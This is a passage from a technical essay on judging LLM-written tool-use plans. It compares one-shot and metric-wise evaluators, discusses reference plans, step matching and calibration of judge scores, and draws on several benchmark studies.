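Like the original draft, the plan with the missing branch gets half the points for completeness. It may also lose 7.5 points for query adherence if the judge rates an answer from the transcripts alone as incomplete. It loses no points on the other five metrics.

The alternative route should give the same answer as the reference plan, and its T2S step can run at the same time as step 1. But the new step's dependency list differs from the reference step's, so the two don't match. Three matches out of four give an F1 of exactly 75%, just short of "Good". The metric-wise evaluator deducts at most 2.5 points, and only if the judge decides that the rewritten T2S instruction no longer forms a pair with the RAG instruction.

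Merging steps 1 and 3 leaves a three-step plan. Two steps match if the judge allows for the changed step numbers. If it doesn't, only the RAG step matches, F1 falls to 29% and the grade is "Extremely Bad". The metric-wise total depends on whether the judge rates the merged request as too complex for T2S. Under the published rule, the request should pass because it contains no more than three trigger phrases (refunds, duration and unhappiness).

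The two evaluators disagree most about the invalid plan. One deducts only 5 points for the missing bracket, but the other gives the plan the lowest grade because of it.

All four variants score higher than 84.8, the best average of any planner in the study, but none gets an A+. A planner that made one of these changes in every plan would rank first in the metric-wise evaluation and have an A+ rate of zero. The contrast is stronger because the plans are short, so one unmatched step in four has a large effect on F1. Extra steps also affect the two verdicts differently.

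Neither evaluator is right about all four. The one-shot evaluator is too harsh on the alternative route, and the metric-wise evaluator is too lenient on a plan that no software can read. For the merged steps, the right verdict depends on whether T2S could run the combined query in time, which neither evaluator can test.

### Why o3-mini has the opposite pattern

The variants could explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, but o3-mini has a high A+ rate and a low total. Its scores on the separate metrics are uneven.

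| Metric | Maximum | o3-mini | Rank of o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-prompt alignment | 20 | 14.89 | 4 | 15.48 |
| Format | 20 | 12.28 | 12 | 17.36 |
| Step executability | 15 | 10.56 | 13 | 11.46 |
| Query adherence | 15 | 13.09 | 2 | 13.37 |
| Dependencies | 10 | 9.06 | 10 | 9.63 |
| Redundancy | 10 | 9.42 | 1 | 9.08 |
| Tool-usage completeness | 10 | 4.76 | 13 | 6.95 |

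Format accounts for 5.1 of the 9.3 points between the two planners, and completeness for another 2.2. Completeness also explains why o3-mini ranks below Llama 3.2 3B, which scores 8.54 on that metric. Without completeness, o3-mini would rise from thirteenth to eleventh, but the correlation between the evaluators would hardly change, at 0.41.

The metric-wise evaluator probably took a lot of points off many o3-mini plans that the one-shot evaluator considered close to the reference. Another possible explanation, that half of o3-mini's plans are excellent and the rest are terrible, is unlikely. If its A+ plans had averaged 95 points, its other plans would have averaged about 53, which is lower than the average for the smallest Llama model. Yet the one-shot evaluator graded three-fifths of those other plans "Good" or "Acceptable".

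Nathan and colleagues don't explain why that would happen, so the reasons below are conjecture.

The one-shot judge may overlook small format errors. Under the metric-wise format prompt, a step loses points for writing "(1, 2)" instead of "(1)" and "(2)", or for mentioning the query without the "(query)" placeholder. A planner that often made these errors would lose many format points. The one-shot prompt also requires matching steps to have the same format and placeholders, but its judge has to check everything at once and may accept a step that clearly does the same job. This could also explain why Claude Sonnet 4 has the second-lowest format score but the fifth-highest A+ rate.

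The low executability score may come from detailed instructions. Including every condition from the query in an instruction helps with adherence, because the adherence judge assumes that each step works perfectly. But the same detail adds trigger phrases, which count against executability. Consistent with this, the three planners with the highest adherence scores (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4) have the lowest executability scores apart from the smallest Llama model. However, overly complex steps should also fail to match the reference plan, so this explanation works only if the reference steps are sometimes complex too or the one-shot judge is lenient about merging.

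The reference plans may not score 100. If they break some of the metric-wise rules, a planner could match them closely and still lose points. The paper reports that reference plans score substantially higher than generated plans, but it doesn't give their average. Running the metric-wise evaluator on every reference plan would be an easy way to check whether they lose points.

Anyone can look for some of these patterns in the public release, which includes plans from all 14 planners for its 200 queries. They would have to grade the plans again, because the release doesn't include the evaluators' scores.

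### Using both verdicts

The simplest way to use the two rankings is to prefer a planner that does well on both. GPT-4o ranks second on each list without lineages, and first and third with them, so it is a safer choice than o3-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each of which leads one ranking and does much worse on the other. A high rank on either list may not predict the quality of the final answer.

For individual plans, a disagreement can help a developer decide what to check.

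| One-shot grade | Metric-wise total | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Nothing further before running the plan |
| Low | High | Whether the plan is a good alternative to the reference or has one fatal fault |
| High | Low | Which steps lost points, and whether the violations are real |
| Low | Low | Nothing, since the plan needs revision |

All four refund variants belong in the second row. A parser would reject the one with invalid JSON, and a person could look at the other three. We don't know how many plans would need such a check, because the study publishes averages for each planner, not both verdicts on each plan. Two evaluators can rank planners differently while agreeing on most plans.

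This approach also needs a reference plan for every query, so it suits testing and development better than live use.

Another option is to rank by one verdict and use the other only to break ties. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams built automatic graders for long research reports. One team ranked the reports by an overall score and used a second signal, which included rubric-based scores, only to break exact ties. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with those from the reference scores, third-best of the eight teams. The winning team scored one quality per call, combined the scores with fixed weights, and reached 0.71.

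The contest doesn't show which method is better, because the teams used different judge models and prompts. Another team also scored about twenty criteria separately and reached only 0.58. For three of the four qualities, a language model produced the initial reference scores and people then checked and revised them, so these scores may favour graders that score plans as that model does.

The one-shot evaluator often produces ties because it has only seven grades. The metric-wise total could break ties between plans with the same grade, and between planners too. For example, Nova Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same A+ rate without lineages, and their totals would put Claude slightly ahead. But tie-breaking would not help a sound alternative plan that received a low grade, because plans would still be ranked by grade first.

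A third approach combines the scores into one number. He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) propose DualJudge in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*. The judge gives each answer an overall score and also compares the evaluation criteria in pairs, rating how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. A formula turns these comparisons into weights for a structured score.

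The comparisons may contradict each other. If accuracy is twice as important as clarity, and clarity is twice as important as brevity, accuracy should be four times as important as brevity. A judge that says six times is slightly inconsistent. The consistency ratio, CR, measures such contradictions and is 0 when there are none. DualJudge uses it to set the balance between the two scores:

α = exp(−7 × CR)

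final score = α × structured score + (1 − α) × overall score

In the example, CR is about 0.016, so the structured score gets a weight of about 0.9. At 0.15, the highest ratio the method accepts, the weight is 0.35. (The paper's introduction calls this "simple averaging", but the method it describes uses these changing weights.)

He et al. tested DualJudge on 620 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, each with one answer known to be better. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the better answer. These results use scores from 1 to 10 and the version of DualJudge described above.

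| Judge | Overall score only | DualJudge |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.83% | 76.95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.81% | 82.10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.70% | 84.07% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.38% | 87.19% |

The two judges that started out weakest gained 6 to 7 points, and the strongest gained nothing. A developer with a strong judge may therefore get little from combining the scores, at least on tasks like those in JudgeBench, which covers subjects such as mathematics, programming and law. Nobody appears to have tested DualJudge on plans.

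The formula would also need changes for the Observe.AI evaluators because their metric weights are fixed, which leaves no pairwise comparisons for calculating a consistency ratio. The ratio would be a poor guide anyway, because it measures whether the judge is consistent about the importance of criteria, not whether it scored the plan correctly. A developer could instead repeat each evaluation and give more weight to the verdict that changes less.

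Blending the two scores would still let good scores make up for a fatal fault. With a weight of 0.9 on the metric-wise total, the refund plan with invalid JSON would get about 0.86 even if its one-shot grade counted as 0. Pass/fail checks for such faults should therefore come before any averaging, and a person should review the plan when the two verdicts differ widely.

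## What a reference plan adds and what it penalizes

A reference plan gives the judge information that isn't in the query or the candidate plan. It can also lower the score of a plan that reaches the same answer in a different way, as happened to the alternative refund plan in the last section.

### What the judge learns from a reference

The refund query doesn't mention call drivers, and nothing in the two-step draft suggests that a step is missing. The reference plan shows the judge that there should also be a T2S step on unhappiness and a step that merges the results. It also shows that this kind of question suits both tools, which a judge wouldn't get from general knowledge because the tools are internal to Observe.AI. Finally, it shows how much work a single step should do.

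In the validation test by Nathan and colleagues, the reference helped most on tool-usage completeness and tool-prompt alignment, which need this kind of knowledge, and hardly at all on format and dependencies.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* measures how reference answers affect the judging of whole plans. Gemini 3 Pro judged 720 human-labeled outputs, 60 from each of 12 planners, with and without reference answers. The counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

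| | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 92.22% | 80.83% |
| Flawed outputs that the judge accepted | 44 of 307 | 96 of 307 |
| Correct outputs that the judge rejected | 12 of 413 | 42 of 413 |
| Average error in the grade, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.059 | 0.118 |

With a reference plan, Gemini accepted fewer than half as many flawed outputs and also rejected far fewer correct ones. The wrong rejections may have dropped because a working solution shows that an unfamiliar tool can do what a step asks.

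A reference doesn't make up for a weaker judge, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently given references, agreed with the human labels only 78.61% of the time, less often than Gemini did without them. Gemini's 11-point gain may also be somewhat inflated. The benchmark's researchers did all the labeling and had also checked the reference plans, so their idea of a correct plan may already have been close to the references.

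### One right answer or many

References can be much less useful when a task has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a judge looked for errors in summaries of articles. When it had a reference summary instead of the article, it scored 0.552, slightly worse than the 0.565 it scored with neither. With the reference, it tended to mark correct sentences as errors, since a good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out.

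The second task used questions with one correct answer each. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with only the reference answer, 0.852 with only the background text and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference answer's advantage is that a correct answer repeats it and is therefore easy to recognize.

Plans fall between these two cases. Any correct plan for the refund query must select only the interactions that are calls and last over 30 minutes. But independent steps can come in any order, and plans can differ to some extent in how they divide the work and reach the answer. A good comparison would check a candidate only against the parts of the reference that every correct plan must share.

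*Agent Planning Benchmark* presents the reference to the judge as one valid solution and instructs the judge to work out whether a different approach would also succeed. A departure from the reference counts as a logic error only if it causes a real problem, such as a step that needs a result no earlier step provides.

The researchers sorted 267 correct outputs by whether they followed the reference plan, and 54 of them, a fifth, did not. The table shows how often each judge accepted the outputs in each group.

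| Judge | Followed the reference (213) | Took a different route (54) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 90.1% | 96.3% |

Gemini rejected four outputs of each kind, a higher rate for the different routes, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. GPT-5 rejected the different routes at a lower rate. These judges therefore don't seem to have a consistent bias against unusual plans, at least when the prompt warns them about it. The prompt isn't entirely neutral, though, because its grading scale for whole plans defines 0.8 as a plan that follows the expert's logic closely and has one minor error. A plan with the same error but a different logic has no obvious grade.

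The one-shot prompt in the Observe.AI study has no such warning. It instructs the judge to assess the candidate only against the reference, so the source of the reference matters more.

### Where the Observe.AI references came from

Nathan and colleagues describe two ways of making a reference plan, both of which start with a draft. For the 100 training and validation queries, Nova Lite, a small Amazon model, wrote the draft, and people revised it step by step. For the 500 test queries, a loop of two GPT-4o modules revised the draft, and people then checked the result.

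In each pass of the loop, the first module examines one step at a time and tags its faults, such as a wrong tool, an overly complex instruction or a question that both T2S and RAG could answer. The second module edits the plan to fix the tagged step, then repairs any dependencies the edit broke. The loop stops after a pass with no changes, or after four passes.

The module that tags faults never receives the query, because leaving it out made the tags more consistent. This explains why the loop missed the error in the refund plan. The module's prompt warns against this mistake, but the module can't determine whether the query asks for calls without seeing it.

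A good plan may still differ greatly from the reference because the procedure for writing references favors certain choices. On the validation queries, the tagging module marked 68 of 400 steps as suitable for both tools, while people marked 56, and the two agreed on 50. Where annotators accepted such a suggestion, the reference gained two extra steps, one for the second tool and one to merge the answers. Annotators also had guidelines to write the shortest plan that would work and to use the word "interaction" unless the query used "call".

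It is harder to tell whether the references favor particular models. Nova Lite wrote the first drafts but gained no visible advantage, since its A+ rate ranks twelfth among the 14 planners. GPT-4o revised the drafts and has one of the two highest A+ rates, but it also ranks near the top on the metric-wise evaluator, so it may just be a good planner. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the references, but two other models scored higher on whole plans.

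The study describes the final human edits as minor, but its results make that doubtful. When the one-shot evaluator graded the loop's finished plans for the test queries, it put only 22.8% in the top two grades and rated 50.8% "Bad" or worse. If each reference were the loop's plan with a word or two changed, most of those plans should have scored near the top, as the uncorrected refund plan did with 98. Either people rewrote many of the plans, or the references came from a different run of the loop. In the second case, two runs often produced quite different plans, and a planner's score would depend partly on which run supplied the reference.

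### How closely two experts agree

Two annotators independently wrote reference plans for the 80 validation queries. Their raw agreement was 83.1%, and their weighted kappa was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.76. Even people with the same training and guidelines don't always write the same plan, so a planner shouldn't be expected to match one person's plan every time.

The kappa is hard to interpret more precisely. It needs two sets of grades, but the one-shot evaluator gave each pair of plans a single similarity grade, and the paper doesn't explain where the second set came from. The evaluator's strict match rule also affects the kappa, since two annotators who had the same idea but split it into different steps would appear to disagree.

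It would be more useful to know how often one annotator's plan received an A+ when graded against the other's. The researchers must have this figure, because they sent every pair graded below "Very Good" to a senior annotator. If it were 75%, o3-mini's A+ rate of 49.75% would be about two-thirds of the human experts' rate, rather than half of a perfect score.

The senior annotator's decision became the reference for each of those queries. Any other plan, even an equally valid one, was no longer used in the grading.

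### The same plan with a lower score

Take a new query: "How do complaints in refund calls differ from complaints in delivery calls?" Suppose this is the reference plan.

| Step | Tool | Instruction | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T2S | Fetch the IDs of refund calls | none |
| 2 | T2S | Fetch the IDs of delivery calls | none |
| 3 | RAG | Find what customers complain about | 1 |
| 4 | RAG | Find what customers complain about | 2 |
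| 5 | LLM | Explain how the complaints differ | 3, 4 |

One planner writes the same five steps but finishes with the refund calls before it starts on the delivery calls.

| Step | Tool | Instruction | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T2S | Fetch the IDs of refund calls | none |
| 2 | RAG | Find what customers complain about | 1 |
| 3 | T2S | Fetch the IDs of delivery calls | none |
| 4 | RAG | Find what customers complain about | 3 |
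| 5 | LLM | Explain how the complaints differ | 2, 4 |

The software would run these two plans identically, because it follows the dependencies, not the order in which the steps are listed. But steps match only if their dependencies are the same. If the judge takes the step numbers literally, step 4 now depends on 3 instead of 2, and step 5 on 2 and 4 instead of 3 and 4, so only three of the five steps match. That gives an F1 of 60%, and the grade is "Bad" because "Acceptable" requires more than 60%.

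A second planner keeps the original order but splits the last step in two, listing the complaints side by side and then explaining the differences. Four of its six steps match, so F1 is 2 × 4 / (6 + 5), or 73%. A third planner makes both changes, and its F1 is 55%. All three plans should produce essentially the same answer as the reference.

A capable judge may ignore differences in step numbers when a plan is reordered, as it may when an extra step causes renumbering, so different judges could grade the same reordered plan differently.

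### Matching the dependency graph

Reordering is the easiest of these problems to fix. A program can represent each plan as a dependency graph, with a node for each step and an arrow from each step to the steps that use its result. It can then compare where each step gets its input instead of comparing step numbers.

The matching starts with steps that have no dependencies and pairs them by tool and meaning. A judge decides whether two instructions mean the same thing. It then pairs steps whose inputs have already been paired. In the reordered plan, step 3 pairs with step 2 of the reference because both fetch delivery calls. Step 4 takes its input from step 3, so it pairs with step 4 of the reference. The last steps pair in the same way, and F1 returns to 100%.

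The drawback of this strict version is that one early mistake removes every later match. In the revised refund plan that still fetched "interactions", step 1 doesn't match the reference. Steps 2 and 3 depend on step 1, and step 4 depends on them, so nothing matches and F1 is 0%. The one-shot rule compares steps one at a time and gives the plan 75%, which is too high.

Scoring the nodes and the arrows separately gives the refund plan partial credit. Three of its four steps have the right tool and instruction, for a node F1 of 75%. Two of its four arrows connect correctly matched steps, for an arrow F1 of 50%. A developer can see from the two scores that the plan has most of the right steps but an error affects how they work together.

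*Agent Planning Benchmark* mentions earlier benchmarks that measure the similarity of plan graphs, and criticizes some of them for assuming a single correct solution. That criticism applies here too. In the alternative refund plan, T2S searches refund calls directly instead of using the IDs from step 1. This plan should work just as well as the reference, but it has a different graph.

### Aligning steps in both directions

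Split steps need a different method. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* has a judge compare the plans in both directions. For each step of the human plan, the judge looks for generated steps that do the same job and assigns one of four labels. It then labels any generated step that serves no human step as unmatched. The study tested plans in plain English and in PDDL, a formal language in which every step is a named action such as "filter by price".

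| What the judge finds | Label | English plans | PDDL plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generated step does the human step's job | Perfect match | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Several generated steps do it between them | Decomposed | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| The generated plan covers only part of it | Partial | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| The generated plan leaves it out | Missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| A generated step serves no human step | Unmatched | 29.4% | 15.4% |

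The first four rows are shares of the human steps, and the last is a share of the generated steps.

F1 depends heavily on how split steps are counted. For a typical English plan in this study, counting only perfect matches gives an F1 of roughly 43%. Also counting decomposed steps, and every generated step that serves a human one, raises it to roughly 79%. On the Observe.AI scale, the plan would move from "Very Bad" to "Good".

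The judge also decides whether each split is useful or harmful, because accepting or rejecting all splits would either miss some real faults or penalize many improvements. A harmful split adds redundant detail or assumes something that may not be true, such as the existence of a button the planner hasn't seen. The researchers also tested whether splitting helped another model carry out the steps. When the model couldn't carry out a step, splitting it made it possible in 68% of cases for English plans and 73% for PDDL plans. But splitting a step that was already compact could make it harder to carry out.

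The human plans in this study also show that a reference's level of detail can be arbitrary. GPT-5 nano generated the plans from checkpoints that experts considered essential to each task, and the researchers then corrected the plans. Checkpoints leave out the ordinary steps between them. The planners, however, were told to keep every step "atomic", meaning that it should do only one thing. Some of the apparent excess detail in their plans must come from this difference in instructions.

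Two-way alignment still penalizes a plan that takes a completely different route from the reference. It also means more work for the judge, which has to label every step of both plans. Zhang's test of reference-grounded judging suggests that checking both directions in one call can cause a judge to miss omissions, so two calls may be safer.

### Several references, or criteria drawn from one

Another approach is to collect more than one reference plan and count only the best match. If *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ are the references, a candidate *P* receives

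score(*P*) = max F1(*P*, *R*ᵢ)

Using several reference plans gives credit to any route that an annotator has written down. For the alternative refund plan, F1 would rise from 75% to 100% if that plan were also a reference. Writing or checking each plan takes people a lot of work, but the Observe.AI team already had two independent plans for each validation query. It could have kept both whenever the senior annotator considered them valid.

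The maximum score over a set of references can't fall as references are added, so queries with three references will tend to produce higher scores than queries with one. This affects a comparison between easy and hard queries if the hard ones have more references, but not a comparison of planners on the same queries.

The other option is to replace the plan with a list of what any good plan must do. For the refund query, the criteria might be these:

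- The plan selects only refund-related calls that last more than 30 minutes.
- It looks for causes of unhappiness in the transcripts.
- It also looks for them in the call-driver data.
- It combines the two sets of findings into one answer.

The alternative route meets all four criteria, while the original draft clearly meets only the second. A judge can apply these criteria without matching steps, so the order of the steps and how the work is divided among them don't matter. The tool-usage completeness metric is a crude version of this idea. It uses one requirement derived from the reference, but tests for a specific pair of steps instead of whether the plan consults both sources.

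Deciding which criteria to include is difficult. "Uses the IDs from step 1" describes the reference accurately but would again exclude the alternative route. Someone has to separate the requirements from the plan writer's habits. Criteria about content also miss mechanical faults, such as a wrong placeholder, which need their own checks.

| Remedy | Reordered steps | Split steps | A different valid route | Main cost |
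|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-graph matching | Handles them | Still penalizes them | Still penalizes it | A matching program |
| Two-way alignment | Handles them if the judge ignores step numbers | Handles them | Still penalizes it | More decisions for the judge |
| Several references | Handles only the versions people wrote | Handles only the versions people wrote | Handles it if it is among the references | Annotators' time |
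| Criteria from a reference | Handles them | Handles them | Usually handles it | Care in choosing the criteria |

For a planner like the one at Observe.AI, graph matching is a sensible first change because it needs no new annotation. Criteria would help most with the plans that still score badly after that. A developer could avoid rewriting every reference by writing criteria only for queries where a person has found a good plan with a low grade.

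### When the reference is wrong

None of these methods helps if the reference contains an error. Suppose the annotator had not corrected "interactions" in the refund plan. Under the strict match rule, a planner that correctly asked for calls would match only three of the four steps and be graded "Acceptable", while a planner that made the same mistake would be graded "Extremely Good".

A judge doesn't always follow a bad reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges reference answers that conflicted with what the models had learned in training. The judges were told to grade by the reference but often didn't. This can protect a correct answer from a faulty reference, but a judge may also ignore a correct reference when its knowledge is out of date.

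The study covers only factual questions, so its findings may not hold for other tasks. A judge of Observe.AI plans would probably follow the reference more often, because it has little prior knowledge of the company's tools that could conflict with the reference. It might still not follow a reference error that contradicts the query, since its input includes the query.

When no human reference exists, as in live use, the judge can write its own. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), a model answers the question first and then uses its answer to grade another. Judges became much better at spotting wrong answers when their own was right, but less accurate when it was wrong, since they could penalize a correct answer for differing from theirs. This risk is greater for plans, because a judge's plan can be valid and still differ from a good candidate.

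The planners' results can help find faulty references. If most of the stronger planners leave out the same reference step, or all write "calls" where the reference has "interactions", a person should check the reference before counting the difference as the planners' error. With 14 plans for each query and prompt, the Observe.AI study has enough data for such a check. The planners may share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong, but annotators can use it to decide which references to reread first.

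## Calibration: what a score or a grade means

A judge can rank plans correctly even if its scores have no fixed meaning. The ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two planners, but deciding whether a planner is good enough to use requires calibration, which means that each score corresponds to a known level of quality as people judge it. Spearman correlation can't test calibration because it uses only the order of the scores.

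### Why 84.8 points and 49.75% aren't comparable

Nathan and colleagues report their two best results side by side, although they come from different planners. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8 out of 100 with the metric-wise evaluator, which looks strong, and o3-mini had an A+ rate of 49.75% with the one-shot evaluator, which looks mediocre. Claude's A+ rate, with the same prompt that scored 84.8, was 30.46%.

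A metric-wise total and an A+ rate would measure different things even for a single planner, because the total is an average with partial credit and the rate is the share of plans above a cut-off. Suppose one planner scores 84.8 on every plan, while another scores 100 on 62% of its plans and 60 on the rest. Both average 84.8, but if only plans above 90 count as excellent, the first planner's share of excellent plans is 0% and the second's is 62%.

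The share of plans counted as successful also depends on the cut-off. The one-shot evaluator put 49.75% of o3-mini's plans in the top two grades, 65.99% in the top three and 80.20% in the top four. Any of these could be reported as a "success rate", so the figure means little unless readers know which grades it includes.

### The metric-wise scale has a high floor

Without lineages, Llama 3.2 1B averages 56.79 points, although the one-shot evaluator graded only 1.52% of its plans (3 of about 197) "Acceptable" or better. A planner can therefore get more than half the points while almost never writing an acceptable plan. The other 13 planners average between 74.06 and 83.33, so most of the comparison is between averages less than 10 points apart.

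The floor is high because six of the seven metrics start with full marks and deduct points for faults. A very short plan has few places to go wrong. As an extreme case, take a plan with one step, which tells the LLM tool to "Answer (query)". The tool has no access to customer data, so the plan can't work. Scored by hand under the published rules, it gets these points:

| Metric | Points | Reason |
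|---|---|---|
| Tool-prompt alignment | 0 of 20 | The LLM tool can't answer the query without data |
| Format | 20 of 20 | The step is well formed and has the "(query)" placeholder |
| Step executability | 15 of 15 | The metric checks only T2S and RAG steps |
| Query adherence | 15 of 15 | The judge must ignore the choice of tool and assume perfect results |
| Dependencies | 10 of 10 | The step depends on no other step |
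| Redundancy | 10 of 10 | Nothing repeats |
| Tool-usage completeness | 10 of 10 | The plan contains neither step of any T2S and RAG pair |
| Total | 80 of 100 | |

Without lineages, six of the 14 planners have a lower average score than this useless plan. A real judge might not award the points for query adherence, but the plan would still score 65. The one-shot evaluator should grade it "Extremely Bad", because the step would match nothing in an ordinary reference plan.

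A developer can use deliberately useless plans like this one to find where the scale starts in practice. If such plans score 65 to 80, a planner's average of 82 is much less impressive than it sounds.

### Lenient and severe judges

A lenient judge rates plans higher than people do, and a severe one rates them lower. The Observe.AI study has an example of each. On its 80 validation plans, Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed with people on seven and rated at least five of those too high. GPT-5 disagreed on eight and rated at least five of those too low. The minimums follow by elimination from the published counts.

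Some of Claude's errors were large. Claude and the annotators gave "Good" to the same nine plans, so none of its errors involved that grade. Claude must therefore have given "Very Good" or "Extremely Good" to at least four plans that the annotators had graded "Acceptable" or lower.

*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) found that judges of research plans were consistently lenient. Language models turned the idea behind a published paper into a research plan, and a judge answered yes-or-no questions about the plan, such as whether it defined a suitable metric. To check the judges, two annotators answered the same questions for 30 plans. The annotators agreed with each other 88.4% of the time, and a third person settled the rest.

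All five judges wrongly passed more criteria than they wrongly failed. Dividing a judge's published recall by its precision gives the rough size of this bias, as the ratio of the number of criteria the judge passed to the number people passed.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Passes compared with people | Cost per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.771 | 0.878 | 0.821 | 14% more | $0.01 |
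| GPT-4.1 | 0.744 | 0.911 | 0.819 | 22% more | $0.07 |
| o4-mini | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.887 | 7% more | $0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.970 | 0.837 | 32% more | $0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.937 | 4% more | $0.17 |

The percentages are approximate because precision and recall are averages over papers. If people would pass a planner on 60% of the criteria, GPT-5-mini would pass it on about 79% and GPT-5 on about 62%. GPT-5-mini has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-4.1-mini, but its scores are further from people's. A developer who wants scores with a fixed meaning should therefore look at precision and recall separately rather than relying on F1.

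How harshly a model grades can depend on the task as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, graded learners' essays too harshly in the comparison of single and separate prompts.

### Separating quality from use of the scale

Two judges may see the same quality in a plan and still give it different scores, because each has its own idea of what deserves a 4. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate the two with a model from educational testing. For an item of quality θ, the probability that a judge gives a score of at least *k* is

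P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β*ₖ*)))

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to score an item above or below the kth cutoff on the scoring scale. A lenient judge has low thresholds. The parameter α measures how sharply the judge separates items on either side of a threshold.

Suppose two judges, both with α = 2, grade a plan with θ = 0.5. The lenient judge's threshold for a 4 is 0, so the plan has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. The stricter judge's threshold is 1, so the chance is 27%. Both judges would still rank the plan the same way against clearly better or worse plans.

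Choi and colleagues applied the model to seven judges. On text tasks such as grading summaries, the estimated quality rose with the human score for every judge, but at a different rate than it did for people. They conclude that the judges measure the same quality as people on a different scale. The difference in scale can't be the whole explanation, because the judges' individual ratings correlated only about 0.2 to 0.5 with human ratings. Rescaling the ratings corrects a consistent difference in standards, but it doesn't help when a judge prefers the wrong summary.

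### Bunched scores

Scores can also lose meaning when they cluster in a narrow range. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts without reference answers. Each prompt had one response that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. Some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. Ratings also varied when the researchers repeated each one ten times with random sampling. The most common rating made up 70% to 80% of the repeats for the most consistent models, but only 40% to 50% for the least consistent.

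Bunched scores produce ties. The next table, calculated from the published agreement rates, shows what happened when the judges scored from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 5.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Preferred response lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
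| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A longer rating scale helps only if the judge can tell the items apart. The longer scale removed many ties from both judges' ratings. For Llama, correct orderings increased by more than twice as much as wrong ones. For InternLM, the two increased by almost the same amount, so the extra levels ordered the previously tied items about as well as chance.

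These judges are older open-weight models, and none had a reference plan. The one-shot evaluator shows no such crowding, possibly because its reference plan gives the judge a fixed point for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 gave each of the seven grades to between 6 and 17 of the validation plans. The metric-wise averages are close together, but averages vary less than the scores they summarize, so the scores for individual plans may not be bunched.

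### How much the pass mark matters

Many evaluations turn scores into a pass or fail, so a small bias matters more. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests planners on household tasks, such as opening a tight jar without using any tool on a forbidden list. Three judges score each plan from 1 to 5 on several qualities. A plan passes only if it breaks no rules and its average score is at least 4 on each of four qualities: feasible use of tools, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

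Liu and colleagues also calculated the pass rates with other pass marks.

| Pass mark | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 84.69% | 77.20% | 69.06% | 35.62% |
| 4.00 | 67.75% | 61.89% | 43.32% | 14.38% |
| 4.33 | 53.75% | 52.44% | 28.99% | 9.15% |
| 5.00 | 14.66% | 20.85% | 5.54% | 1.31% |

GPT-5's success rate as a planner can be 85% or 15%, depending on the pass mark. The ranking of the ten planners is much more stable. Rankings at pass marks of 3.00 and 5.00 have a Spearman correlation of about 0.8, although GPT-5-mini overtakes GPT-5 at the stricter mark.

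The human check of these judges supports the ranking more than the pass rates. Eight annotators with PhD-level training scored the final plans from 240 attempts, one annotator per attempt. More than 80% of their scores were within one point of the three judges' average. But raising the pass mark by a third of a point, from 4.00 to 4.33, lowers GPT-5's pass rate by 14 percentage points. If the judges scored plans a third of a point too high, they could inflate the pass rate and still be within one point of the annotators.

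The check also doesn't measure the direction of disagreements, so it can't show whether the judges were lenient or severe. Agreement was weakest on physical plausibility and effectiveness, which both count towards the pass mark. Only one person scored each plan, so agreement between human scorers can't be measured.

### Correcting the A+ rate

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, simple algebra can correct a pass rate. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires two figures:

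- Sensitivity is the share of truly A+ plans that the judge grades A+.
- Specificity is the share of other plans that the judge grades below A+.

The A+ plans that a judge reports are a mixture of correct and false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

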